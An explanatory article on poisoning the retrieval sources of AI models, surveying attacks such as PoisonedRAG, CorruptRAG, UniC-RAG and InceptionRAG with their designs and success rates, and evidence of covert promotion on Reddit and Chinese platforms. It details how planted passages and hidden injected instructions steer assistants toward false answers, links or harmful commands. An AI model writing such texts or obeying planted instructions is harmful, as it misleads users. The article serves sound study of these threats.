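# Poisoning the sources of commercial AI assistants, and how to research it without carrying out the attack

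## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what does it mean to poison it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a system retrieves passages from an outside source, such as a company's files or the open web, and gives them to a language model to use in answering a question. Without retrieval, the model relies on its training, so it lacks more recent information. It also sometimes states falsehoods confidently, an error called hallucination. Retrieval reduces both problems but eliminates neither. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the products that use RAG.

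With retrieval, the assistant's answer depends on text that strangers may have written. In RAG poisoning, an attacker adds or alters text in the corpus, the collection the assistant retrieves from, so that the assistant retrieves that text and gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker needs only write access, which is the ability to add or change text in a source the assistant reads, and does not have to break into the model or interfere with the user's question.

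### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the Marlow 2, an invented water-filter jug, removes lead. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a design close to that of Bing's chatbot at the time. One model rewrites the question as simpler search queries, perhaps "Marlow 2 lead test" and "jug filters lead removal". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query. A second model summarises the pages, and a third writes a reply from the summaries, with in-text citations. In its own experiments, *GEO* leaves out the summaries and gives GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results.

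At the last stage, the model receives a single long prompt. In those experiments, it opened with instructions to use only the supplied search results, keep a journalistic tone and follow every sentence with a citation. The question came next, followed by the text of the five sources. The model in this set-up does not visit the pages or look up their authors. If one of the five is a forum comment claiming that the Marlow 2 removes all lead, that claim appears in the prompt next to whatever a testing laboratory published.

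Citations give the user only limited protection. Aggarwal and colleagues write that an ideal system's citations should support every statement in the answer, and that each citation should accurately support the statement it accompanies. An answer that repeats the forum comment and links to it meets both standards but is still wrong.

A web assistant can let a search engine choose the passages, but a system that searches its own database needs a retriever, the component that selects the passages most relevant to a question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how the documents are usually prepared. Software cuts them into chunks, each small enough to have one subject and large enough to make sense alone. An encoder then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When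 a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and scores every chunk by how close its embedding is to the question's.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first measures how much a text concerns water safety and the second how much it concerns kitchen design (in a real embedding, no single number has such a clear meaning). The question about lead gets (0.9, 0.1), a passage on lead tests gets (0.8, 0.2) and a passage on jug colours gets (0.1, 0.9). The dot product, a common score, multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, giving 0.74 for the passage on lead tests and 0.18 for the one on jug colours. In top-k retrieval, the retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is a small number such as five or ten. Many systems then use another model to re-rank those passages. The score measures only relevance,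 so a false passage about lead can score as high as a true one.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, compress the pipeline into one line:

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question using its instructions and passages that a retriever selects from a corpus. Someone who can add text to the corpus may change the answer without changing the model, the retriever, the question or the instructions.

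In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named RAG, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely the system's answers follow the documents it searches. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They then listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates and asked the system who held each position, without retraining the model between runs. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

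Lewis and colleagues rightly presented this "human-writable" memory as an advantage, because an operator can update the system by editing documents. An attacker can use the same property, but the experiment does not settle how easily. It replaced a whole encyclopaedia, whereas an attacker usually controls a few passages among millions. The model that wrote the answers was also tiny by present standards, with 400 million parameters.

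### Where the passages come from

How hard it is to poison an assistant depends a good deal on what it reads.

The early research mostly assumed a closed database, such as a company's manuals or a fixed copy of Wikipedia. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes such a database as a static collection with limited write access, usually searched once per question. An outsider has to find a way to add text to it, which an employee may already have. The planted text then has to outscore the other passages in the database, and a well-targeted one has a good chance of doing so.

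Live web search reverses which step is hard. Anyone can publish a page, so the hard part is exposure, meaning that the poisoned text is retrieved and reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting pages to rank is difficult enough to sustain a conventional search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

A deep-research agent, such as OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research, runs many web searches on one question and writes a cited report. It writes its queries as it goes, and they vary from run to run, so an attacker cannot know them in advance. Zhang and colleagues found that for many topics the searches still kept returning the same few pages of user-generated content, which the public can post or edit, as on Reddit or Wikipedia. OmniThink, an open research agent, fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group of product comparisons.

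Some assistants also store user memory, saving notes or past conversations and retrieving them in later sessions. An outsider normally has no direct access to this store, but the assistant may copy planted text into it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that ChatGPT plugins could save a conversation together with the documents retrieved during it, so an attack could outlast the session in which it began.

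### Poisoning and its neighbours

Several other practices resemble RAG poisoning, and writers do not always distinguish between them. The table shows what each might look like if someone wanted assistants to recommend the Marlow 2.

| Practice | Example | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| RAG poisoning | A forum comment reports a laboratory test that never took place | The corpus (D) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text on a review page orders any AI model to recommend the jug | The corpus (D), with text that passes for instructions (P) |
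| Training-data poisoning | Someone plants praise for the jug where a developer gathers training text | The model (F) or the retriever (R) |
| Honest generative engine optimization | The maker publishes its real test results clearly, with figures and sources | The corpus (D) |

In training-data poisoning, the planted text affects what the model learns, and the effect stays in the model's parameters wherever it runs. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from corpus poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the collection of documents and not the retriever. A poisoned model may need retraining, but an operator who finds a poisoned document in the collection can delete it, and later answers will no longer draw on it unless a copy survives in a cache or a memory.

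Training-data poisoning and knowledge-base poisoning can overlap. A false edit to Wikipedia may end up in both a training set and a search result, and Zou and colleagues take their estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could edit from research on training-data poisoning. Tran and colleagues describe TrojanRAG, an attack that trains a compromised retriever to fetch the attacker's documents whenever a question contains a trigger. The terms overlap too. Mu and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean poisoning of the knowledge base, and report that it is the largest topic in the RAG-security literature, at 28.4%.

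Indirect prompt injection plants instructions in text that a model will process. It works because the model receives its instructions and the retrieved text in the same stream, so it may treat a sentence in a retrieved page as a command. Greshake and colleagues showed this on Bing Chat, among other systems. They found that the chatbot in Microsoft Edge's sidebar could pick up instructions from the page a user had open, even when the user couldn't see the text.

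This difference matters for defence because a filter can look for sentences that give orders to an AI model, but an invented test result has the same form as a real one. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms, and they add that such instructions are not written so that a retriever will select them. They were arguing that their own attack was better than a rival, so the comparison deserves some caution.

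In practice, poisoning and injection overlap. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertising among the possible results of an injection, and a poisoner might want the same results. They also expected attackers to promote their pages with ordinary search optimisation. Tran and colleagues sort planted documents by function, such as providing misleading evidence, supplying context tied to a trigger, or carrying instructions. One page can contain both a false claim and an instruction to treat it as true.

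Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the hardest practice to distinguish from poisoning. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes GEO's aim as making web content more visible in the responses of AI search systems. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, wanted to help website owners who stood to lose visitors once assistants answered questions directly. They tried nine ways of rewriting a page, including using a more authoritative tone, simplifying the language, and adding statistics, quotations and sources, and reported visibility gains of up to 40%. They called their methods "non-adversarial" and contrasted them with work that inserts specially constructed strings of text to promote a product.

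Taken literally, the definition of a poisoned document also covers honest GEO, since the jug's maker writes text so that a system will retrieve it and answer favourably. The difference must be deception, either about the facts or about who is speaking. A maker that publishes true results in plain words may well improve the answer. If it invents the results, the same style of writing becomes poisoning, and Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to use GEO techniques for this purpose. Other cases are less clear. A maker who posts as a satisfied customer may deceive readers about who is speaking without writing a false sentence about lead. A tool told to add statistics may add wrong ones without anyone intending it, and *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* considers how reliable flags for numerical faithfulness are.

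### A short history

Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020 to combine a trained model with an editable memory. Security research lagged until after ChatGPT's release, when companies began connecting chatbots to search engines. Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023.

In October of that year, Zhong and colleagues attacked the retriever. Their program started from an ordinary passage and swapped words and word fragments one at a time until the passage's embedding was close to those of many questions. With fifty such passages, prepared using general-knowledge questions, at least one appeared among the top 20 results for 94% of the questions in a test on financial documents. The attack required access to the retriever's internals and produced unnatural text. The passages did not work on retrievers of a different family,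 and they failed on every test question when the system used BM25, an older method that matches words. The attack mostly targeted search results, with no language model writing an answer from them.

Zou and colleagues filled that gap in February 2024 with PoisonedRAG, which they present as the first knowledge-corruption attack on RAG. The attack plants a few texts that make a system give a chosen answer to a chosen question. Like much of the work that followed, it assumed that the attacker could write to the corpus. GEO research had studied the web, where anyone can publish, but its experiments usually fixed the list of search results beforehand and so assumed that the page would be retrieved. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid both assumptions by looking for pages that the public can edit and that research agents already retrieve.

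They tested open agents by altering search results before they reached the model, so nothing false went online. They could not do this with OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents, whose retrieval runs on the companies' own servers. A full test of those agents would have meant putting poisoned text on the live web, where other people and their assistants could find it. This leaves two questions: how serious the threat is to the assistants people actually use, and how researchers may study it without carrying out the attack.

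## How does a poisoned document change the answer, and how many does it take?

A poisoned document works by taking one of the few places for retrieved passages in the model's prompt. To get in, it only has to outscore the lowest-ranked of the k passages that the retriever would otherwise keep. How the model will then use the false passage is less certain. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to make the result more reliable with fewer planted texts.

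### An example with three places

Suppose a shop's assistant retrieves three passages for each question (k = 3), and a customer asks whether the Marlow 2, the invented water-filter jug, removes lead. Three genuine passages rank highest. A laboratory test that found no lead removal scores 0.82, a buyers' guide that lists the jug as a chlorine filter scores 0.79, and the maker's leaflet, which mentions no certification for lead, scores 0.74.

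An attacker now adds a report of a test that never took place. It scores 0.86 and replaces the leaflet. A second planted text, a fake customer review that mentions the same test, scores 0.85 and replaces the buyers' guide.

| Poisoned texts added | First passage | Second passage | Third passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Laboratory test: no lead removed (0.82) | Buyers' guide: chlorine only (0.79) | Leaflet: no lead certification (0.74) |
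| One | False test: all lead removed (0.86) | Laboratory test: no lead removed (0.82) | Buyers' guide: chlorine only (0.79) |
| Two | False test: all lead removed (0.86) | False review: all lead removed (0.85) | Laboratory test: no lead removed (0.82) |

One poisoned text leaves the model with two genuine passages and one false one. A second leaves the laboratory result as the only genuine passage, so it looks like the outlier. Each planted text both adds a false claim and displaces a genuine passage. The prompt contains no sign that the leaflet and the guide were candidates.

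The first planted text scored 0.86, but any score above 0.74 would have put it in the prompt. A score below that cut-off would have left the answer unchanged. The cut-off rises only if the shop adds more passages that closely match the question, so adding a million passages about garden furniture would leave it at 0.74.

### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Zou and colleagues put this into mathematical form in PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks M target questions, q₁ to q_M, and a target answer for each, a₁ to a_M. The attacker then adds N texts per question to the corpus D. The symbol Γ stands for all the planted texts together, so the poisoned corpus is D ∪ Γ. The retriever scores each text t against a question q:

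score(q, t) = Sim(f_Q(q), f_T(t))

Here f_Q and f_T produce the embeddings and Sim compares them, for instance with a dot product. E(q; D ∪ Γ) is the top-k set from the poisoned corpus. The attacker wants to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) × Σᵢ 1[ LLM(qᵢ, E(qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = aᵢ ]

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate, which is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer.

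An attacker can seldom solve this problem directly, because that would require the contents of the corpus and the internals of the model. Text also changes a word at a time, which rules out the usual methods of gradual numerical adjustment. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to be in the top-k set for its question. The generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when the planted text is the only passage it receives. They reason that a text that produces the target answer on its own is more likely to produce it alongside other passages.

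The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, so any retriever would select it, but it contains no answer. A fluent false statement contains an answer but may be worded too differently from the question to be selected. Zou and colleagues tested both cases on Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with passages from Wikipedia. When they planted bare copies of the questions, the retriever selected all of them, but only 3% of the answers were the ones the attacker wanted. When they planted only the false statements, the retriever selected 48% of them and the attack succeeded on 69% of the questions.

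Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts joined together, written S ⊕ I. S is meant to get the text retrieved, and I is meant to make the model give the false answer. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect the retriever and uses the question itself as S, which raises the similarity score without contradicting the false statement in I. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and can tune S against them. The extra knowledge made little difference on Natural Questions, where both versions had a 97% success rate. On HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one passage, the black-box version did better, at 99% against 94%. Zou and colleagues suspect that tuning slightly garbles the meaning of the text.

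The conflict did not arise on HotpotQA, where the false statements alone resembled the questions closely enough for the retriever to select 99% of them, and the attack succeeded every time. Later attacks still kept the two-part design. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it in several of the attacks it covers, including some whose second part is an instruction instead of a false claim.

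### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of three sets, including MS-MARCO, which uses web documents collected through Bing. All the questions had short factual answers, such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*, and GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer for each. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages (k = 5). In the standard set-up, Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

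The black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, in a database of 2,681,468 honest texts, and on 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO. With seven other models, the success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 97% for GPT-4. Preparing each poisoned text took fewer than three queries to GPT-4 on average. In a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets, as one would expect if only the passages near the cut-off matter.

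These figures come from GPT-4-era models, and papers on defences have since measured newer ones. The design also favours the attacker, because the researchers planted five texts and the system retrieved five. On Natural Questions, the planted texts made up 96% of those retrieved. In most cases the model had almost nothing else to read, so the 97% mainly measures whether a model will repeat what all its sources say.

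In a separate test that better shows how many documents an attack takes, Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five and measured how often the black-box attack succeeded.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

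One false passage among four clean ones produced the attacker's answer about half the time. A clean passage need not contain the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. So there may be only one or two passages that contradict a poisoned one, and sometimes none. The instructions in PoisonedRAG probably helped the attacker too, since they told the model to answer from the supplied passages and to say it didn't know if the answer wasn't there.

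The 97% includes some questions that the system already failed to answer correctly without the attack. Before the attack, it answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly. If it then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of the 100 questions, between 67 and 70 of those answers had changed from right to wrong. In the rest, the attacker's answer replaced a different error or an admission that the system didn't know.

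The scoring was also slightly generous, because a computer counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One planted text claimed that John Williams had written the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe. GPT-4 repeated this but added that the composer was really Andrew Lloyd Webber, and this still counted as a success. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

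Zou and colleagues found two reasons why some attacks failed. Sometimes unpoisoned passages remained in the top five, and the model based its answer on them. Other times the planted text included the correct answer. One text stated that the ion "typically known as the acetate ion" was now called the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 answered that it was the acetate ion.

In the black-box setting, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 untargeted questions, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tested the system with ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

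### One text that discredits the others

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easier to detect. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one. A single text that only states a false answer can be outweighed by the genuine passages beside it, so CorruptRAG's text also mentions the correct answer and describes it as outdated. This exploits the tendency of language models to trust recent information. In the Marlow 2 example, a planted text might claim that the tests finding no lead removal were carried out on an older filter. The genuine laboratory report would then seem to confirm the attacker's account. A second version of the attack rewrites the text as continuous prose so that it can also influence the answers to related questions.

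Like PoisonedRAG, the experiment used 100 questions from each of the three sets and retrieved five passages. The attacker had no access to the retriever's internals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 84% to 98% across GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. When they limited the black-box version of PoisonedRAG to one text, its success rates were 52% to 83%. GPT-4o was generally the hardest of the four models to mislead, at 84% to 89%.

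Both attacks got their text into the top five almost every time, so retrieval does not explain the gap. CorruptRAG did better because its text dealt with the opposing evidence, which also seems to make it less sensitive to how many passages the system retrieves. In Zou and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, success with five planted texts fell to 41% when the system retrieved 50 passages. CorruptRAG's rates stayed about the same as the number of passages rose from 5 to 30. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and retrieved different numbers of passages, but it suggests that an attacker does not need to outnumber the honest passages.

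Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the correct answer to each question. This is a small obstacle for stable facts, since an attacker can usually get the answer by asking the assistant beforehand. For a price or a news event, the honest sources may have been updated by the time a user asks, and the planted text would then be discrediting an outdated answer.

### A hundred texts for hundreds of questions

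PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG prepare each text for a single question, so an attacker targeting 500 questions needs at least 500 texts. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number to 100 by grouping similar questions and tailoring one text to each group.

The headline figure is a success rate above 90% with 100 planted texts and a large set of questions, such as 2,000. The main experiments are smaller, with 500 questions in each of four databases, and use Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to write the answers. On average, at least one planted text reached the model for 93.2% of the questions, and the model gave the response the attacker wanted for 81.2%. Success was lowest, at 68.2%, in a database of 47.8 million Wikipedia passages with k = 5, and highest, at 92.2%, on HotpotQA with k = 20. HotpotQA was also the default dataset for the experiments that varied the number of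 questions, which may explain the higher headline figure.

UniC-RAG also differs in aiming for the same response to all twenty questions, because one text cannot supply twenty different false answers. That response might be a link to the attacker's website, a refusal to answer or a harmful computer command. By default, the second part of each text is an injected instruction, so the attack as tested is mostly indirect prompt injection, delivered in a text designed to be retrieved. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well one document could spread many separate falsehoods.

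The attack's success rate depended on the response the attacker wanted. On HotpotQA with k = 5, the attack succeeded for 81% to 98% of questions when that response was a link, 85% to 86% when it was a refusal, and 46% to 57% when it was a harmful command. For harmful commands, a planted text still reached the model for 88% to 90% of questions, so the model often received the text without producing the command.

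The two conditions conflict here too. When Geng and colleagues lengthened the part of each text meant for the retriever, the retriever selected the texts more often. Attack success rose at first and then fell, because the added wording crowded out the part meant for the model. More rounds of tuning had a similar effect.

Using fewer texts made the attack less successful. On Natural Questions with k = 5, UniC-RAG succeeded for 82.2% of the questions with 100 texts. Jamming, an earlier attack designed to make a system refuse to answer, succeeded for 97.2% with 500 texts, one per question. UniC-RAG also assumes that the attacker has full access to the retriever's parameters. Geng and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because most leading retrievers are open source. The assumption is fair for an assistant built from public components, but less obvious for one that uses a commercial search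 engine.

### Two texts that look harmless apart

In all these attacks, a single document contains everything needed to mislead the model. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the falsehood between two documents. For the Marlow 2, one planted text might report that another invented jug, the Corran 5, removed all lead in a test. The other might mention that the Corran 5 and the Marlow 2 use the same filter. Neither text claims that the Marlow 2 removes lead, but a model that receives both can infer it. A check that examines passages one at a time may flag neither.

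The attack planted two texts per question and the system retrieved ten passages, so genuine passages outnumbered the planted ones by four to one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions from Natural Questions, 90.3% from HotpotQA and 83.3% from MS-MARCO. Under the same limits, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32.3%, 76.2% and 51.3%.

Zou and colleagues call it necessary for each planted text to produce the target answer on its own. InceptionRAG shows that this generation condition is stricter than it needs to be, because its pairs of texts are designed to work only together. Zou and colleagues' own formula requires only that the retrieved set as a whole produce the target answer.

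Success depended on the model's ability to connect the two texts. Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer for only 46% of the Natural Questions, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of attack. This is plausible, because a model that misses the connection cannot draw the false conclusion. But Llama-2-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash also differ in age, developer and training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning ability or size.

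Splitting the falsehood between two texts accounts for only part of the attack's success. The texts also carried short labels, some presenting them as authoritative and others prompting the model to link them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash and no labels, success was 42% on Natural Questions, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS-MARCO. Labels picked at random from a prepared pool added between one and eight percentage points, and the rest of the gain came from tuning. A label that directs the model to make an inference is close to an injected instruction, which weakens the claim that each text looks innocent when read alone.

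The attacker tuned the labels for each question by trial and error. Before planting anything, the attacker could submit the question with the two texts, look at the reply and try another label, up to 25 times. Most successes took only a few attempts. When the attacker had to use the same pair of labels for every question, success with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell to 50% on Natural Questions, 65% on HotpotQA and 22% on MS-MARCO. The higher figures therefore apply to an attacker who can test on the target system, and they might not hold if the model changes between the testing and a user's question.

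### What the success rates assume

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as the probability of retrieval multiplied by the probability of the target answer. For a deployed assistant, there is an earlier step to include:

Pr(attack succeeds) = Pr(text is in the corpus) × Pr(retrieval, once it is there) × Pr(target answer, once retrieved)

In all four experiments the first term was 1, because the researchers added the texts to their own databases. If a website's moderators removed nine out of ten planted texts before anyone asked the question, a laboratory rate of 97% would fall to about 10% per planted text. For an employee who can edit the company's files, the first term may be close to 1, so the laboratory rates are a better guide.

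The attacker also knows the questions in advance. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG even copy the question into the planted text, although real users phrase things in their own way. PoisonedRAG tested the effect of rewording by planting the texts first and then having GPT-4 reword each target question five times. Black-box success dropped from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. UniC-RAG was less robust on MS-MARCO, where rewording cut its success rate from 73.2% to 53.4% with k = 5. InceptionRAG's two texts both stayed in the top ten for 99.9% of reworded questions, though this measures only retrieval.

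The attacker therefore does not need the exact wording of a question, but still has to predict its subject and choose a false answer. A company that wants to promote a jug can easily predict that people will ask about jugs, but they may ask which one to buy, and that question has no single correct answer. Zou and colleagues name biased product recommendations as one possible use of the attack, but they tested questions with definite answers because those are easier to score. Their rates do not show how far a few planted texts would shift a recommendation.

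The corpus in these experiments is a fixed copy, so nobody corrects or deletes the planted text or publishes a rebuttal. This models a neglected company database reasonably well but web search poorly, even with MS-MARCO, whose documents came from Bing. The researchers searched those documents with their own retriever, so the results do not show whether Bing would have ranked a planted page highly enough for an assistant to find it.

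The main results come from systems that search once, using the user's question. Zou and colleagues also tried the black-box attack on an agent that writes its own search phrases and can search again after reading the results. The attack's success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. The paper does not establish why, but one likely reason is that a text written to match the user's question is a weaker match for a short search phrase, such as the title of a television series. This agent still searched a closed database that already contained the poisoned texts.

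## Who can write to the sources assistants read, and who already does?

The laboratory attacks described so far began with the poisoned text already in the corpus. An attacker targeting a deployed assistant has to put it there, and how hard that is depends on the source.

| Source | Who can write to it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| User-generated content, such as Reddit | Almost anyone, usually after registering | Moderators, spam filters and account bans |
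| A new website | Anyone who registers a domain | The page has to rank well in search |
| An assistant's memory | The user, and anyone who gets the user to click a crafted link | The click, and the assistant's own filters |
| Company files | Employees and others with editing rights | Access permissions |
| Company mail | Anyone who knows an address | Mail filters and filters for injected instructions |

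News reports about poisoning often treat three different findings as one. An attempt means someone published or sent text to influence an assistant. Exposure means the text reached the model, and the usual evidence is a citation. A changed answer is one the assistant would not have given without the text, so proving it requires a comparison. There is plenty of evidence of attempts, less of exposure and very little of changed answers.

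### How much of what assistants cite is open to anyone

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, graded the pages that assistants cite by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. They rated the barrier low for sites where users or owners can publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, medium for news media and companies with an editorial process, and high for universities and governments. They counted the official websites of political parties separately.

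On 4 September 2025 they asked 20 questions about each of 14 political parties, nine Japanese and five American. They asked each question five times on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, and collected 4,200 answers. Their headline figure was that about 30% of citations went to low-barrier sources. In the detailed results, the share was 30.9% for Gemini on American parties, but on Japanese parties it was 19.9% for Gemini and 7.2% for GPT-5. The parties' own websites, which outsiders can't edit, made up over 60% of citations in Japan and between 27% and 44% in the United States.

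A cited page did not necessarily shape the answer. Mochizuki and colleagues compared the sentences in each answer with those in the pages it cited, and found that low-barrier pages were less common among the close matches than among cited pages overall. Citation counts may therefore overstate the influence of low-barrier pages, although the comparison could miss claims that an assistant took from a page and reworded.

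The questions were about party policy, on which the party is the official source. Someone choosing a water-filter jug has no such official source and may reasonably want to know what other buyers think, so user-generated content could matter more for questions like that. In tests by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, such content supplied nearly a quarter of the citations in deep-research agents' reports.

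The grading also measures only how hard it is to post something. On Reddit, the harder part may be keeping it there.

### Promotion on Reddit

Reddit is an obvious target for marketers. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have deals to use its content, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cites a finding by the search-analytics company Ahrefs that Reddit appeared in 5.5% of Google's AI Overviews, more than any other source. Some companies, including Sonos and Wayfair, have openly joined Reddit discussions to answer customers or correct errors, while others hide their involvement.

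The best-known complaint comes from r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. In late May 2026, its moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), the moderators said companies selling these products were posting to influence AI search engines. The moderators now confine both subjects to weekly discussion threads.

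In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs relays a moderator's description of the method. Someone posts a vague question that will attract strong opinions, such as whether vitamin D deserves its reputation. Once the discussion is busy, other accounts mention a brand in passing. Some of these accounts have been "warmed up" with enough ordinary posts to look like typical users, and others belong to real people a company has paid. The moderator feared that stricter rules would punish innocent people.

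404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a suspected case. A person apparently worried about cholesterol posted screenshots from an app for tracking peptide doses, then added a link to the app after other users replied. The community's moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had started it and used bots to write some of the comments.

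All this is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that any succeeded. The moderators could see the posts and accounts but not what assistants did with them, and neither article identifies an answer that cited the posts or changed because of them. The aim of influencing AI is also partly a guess, since a disguised advertisement for an app would be worth posting for its human readers alone.

Reddit removes much of this material. TechCentral.ie reports that Reddit's systems flag about 25,000 suspicious posts a day, and that users' exposure to spam in the first quarter was 20% lower than a year earlier. Both figures come from Reddit and leave out the posts its systems miss. In the same article, a marketing agency says it found that ChatGPT quickly quotes some of its posts, while Reddit immediately removes others.

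Otterly.AI, an AI-search visibility company, reports that it built four Reddit communities and filled them with artificial engagement for 60 days. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) counts 240 posts, 1,485 subscribers and 474 citations by AI systems. Reddit then removed all four communities for content manipulation, and Tousseyn writes that the citations disappeared with them. If the company's count is right, the posts reached assistants, but the count doesn't show whether they changed any answers. The ban shows that a platform can cut off exposure by deleting the source.

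### A paid network on Chinese platforms

The most detailed evidence of organised promotion comes from China, where agencies openly sell placement in AI answers. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps one such operation from the accounts that publish its articles to the assistants that cite them.

They began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor of generative engine optimization (GEO). The accounts that published those articles became the starting point for a search. A language model picked out the names of likely clients from the titles of an account's other articles. The researchers discarded names that were too general or too famous, searched the platforms for the rest, and recorded every account with one of the names in a title. They accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one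 sign of coordination:

- it wrote about several of the clients
- it shared a title, or a close copy of one, with another account promoting the same client
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

They then searched the accepted accounts for more client names, and continued until few new accounts turned up.

The search found 3,755 accounts on Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them, which had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Nearly all the promotion for lesser-known clients was for ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, cat food, skincare and loans, rather than the gambling and counterfeit goods that dominate search spam. The most common format was a ranked list of products with the client at the top. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, ranked lists and buyers' questions about which brand to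 choose together rose from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

The network's size is much less certain than its existence. Only 11% of the articles counted as promotional had an identified client's name in the title, and software classified the rest from the wording or the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles. The researchers report that 92.3% of the accounts their rule accepted in a test sample belonged to the network. But the checker judged 65 of the 72 accounts in that sample to be network accounts, so accepting all 72 would have been right 90% of the time. The rule also accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. The search probably missed about a third of the Bilibili accounts it could have found by client name, which would make the count too low.

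The evidence of coordination is stronger. One bicycle brand appeared in 1,185 articles by 188 accounts. About half of the Bilibili articles that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title did so within an hour. The median Bilibili account had nine followers, so its articles can't have been much use for advertising to Bilibili's own readers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network relies on search engines and assistants to find the articles.

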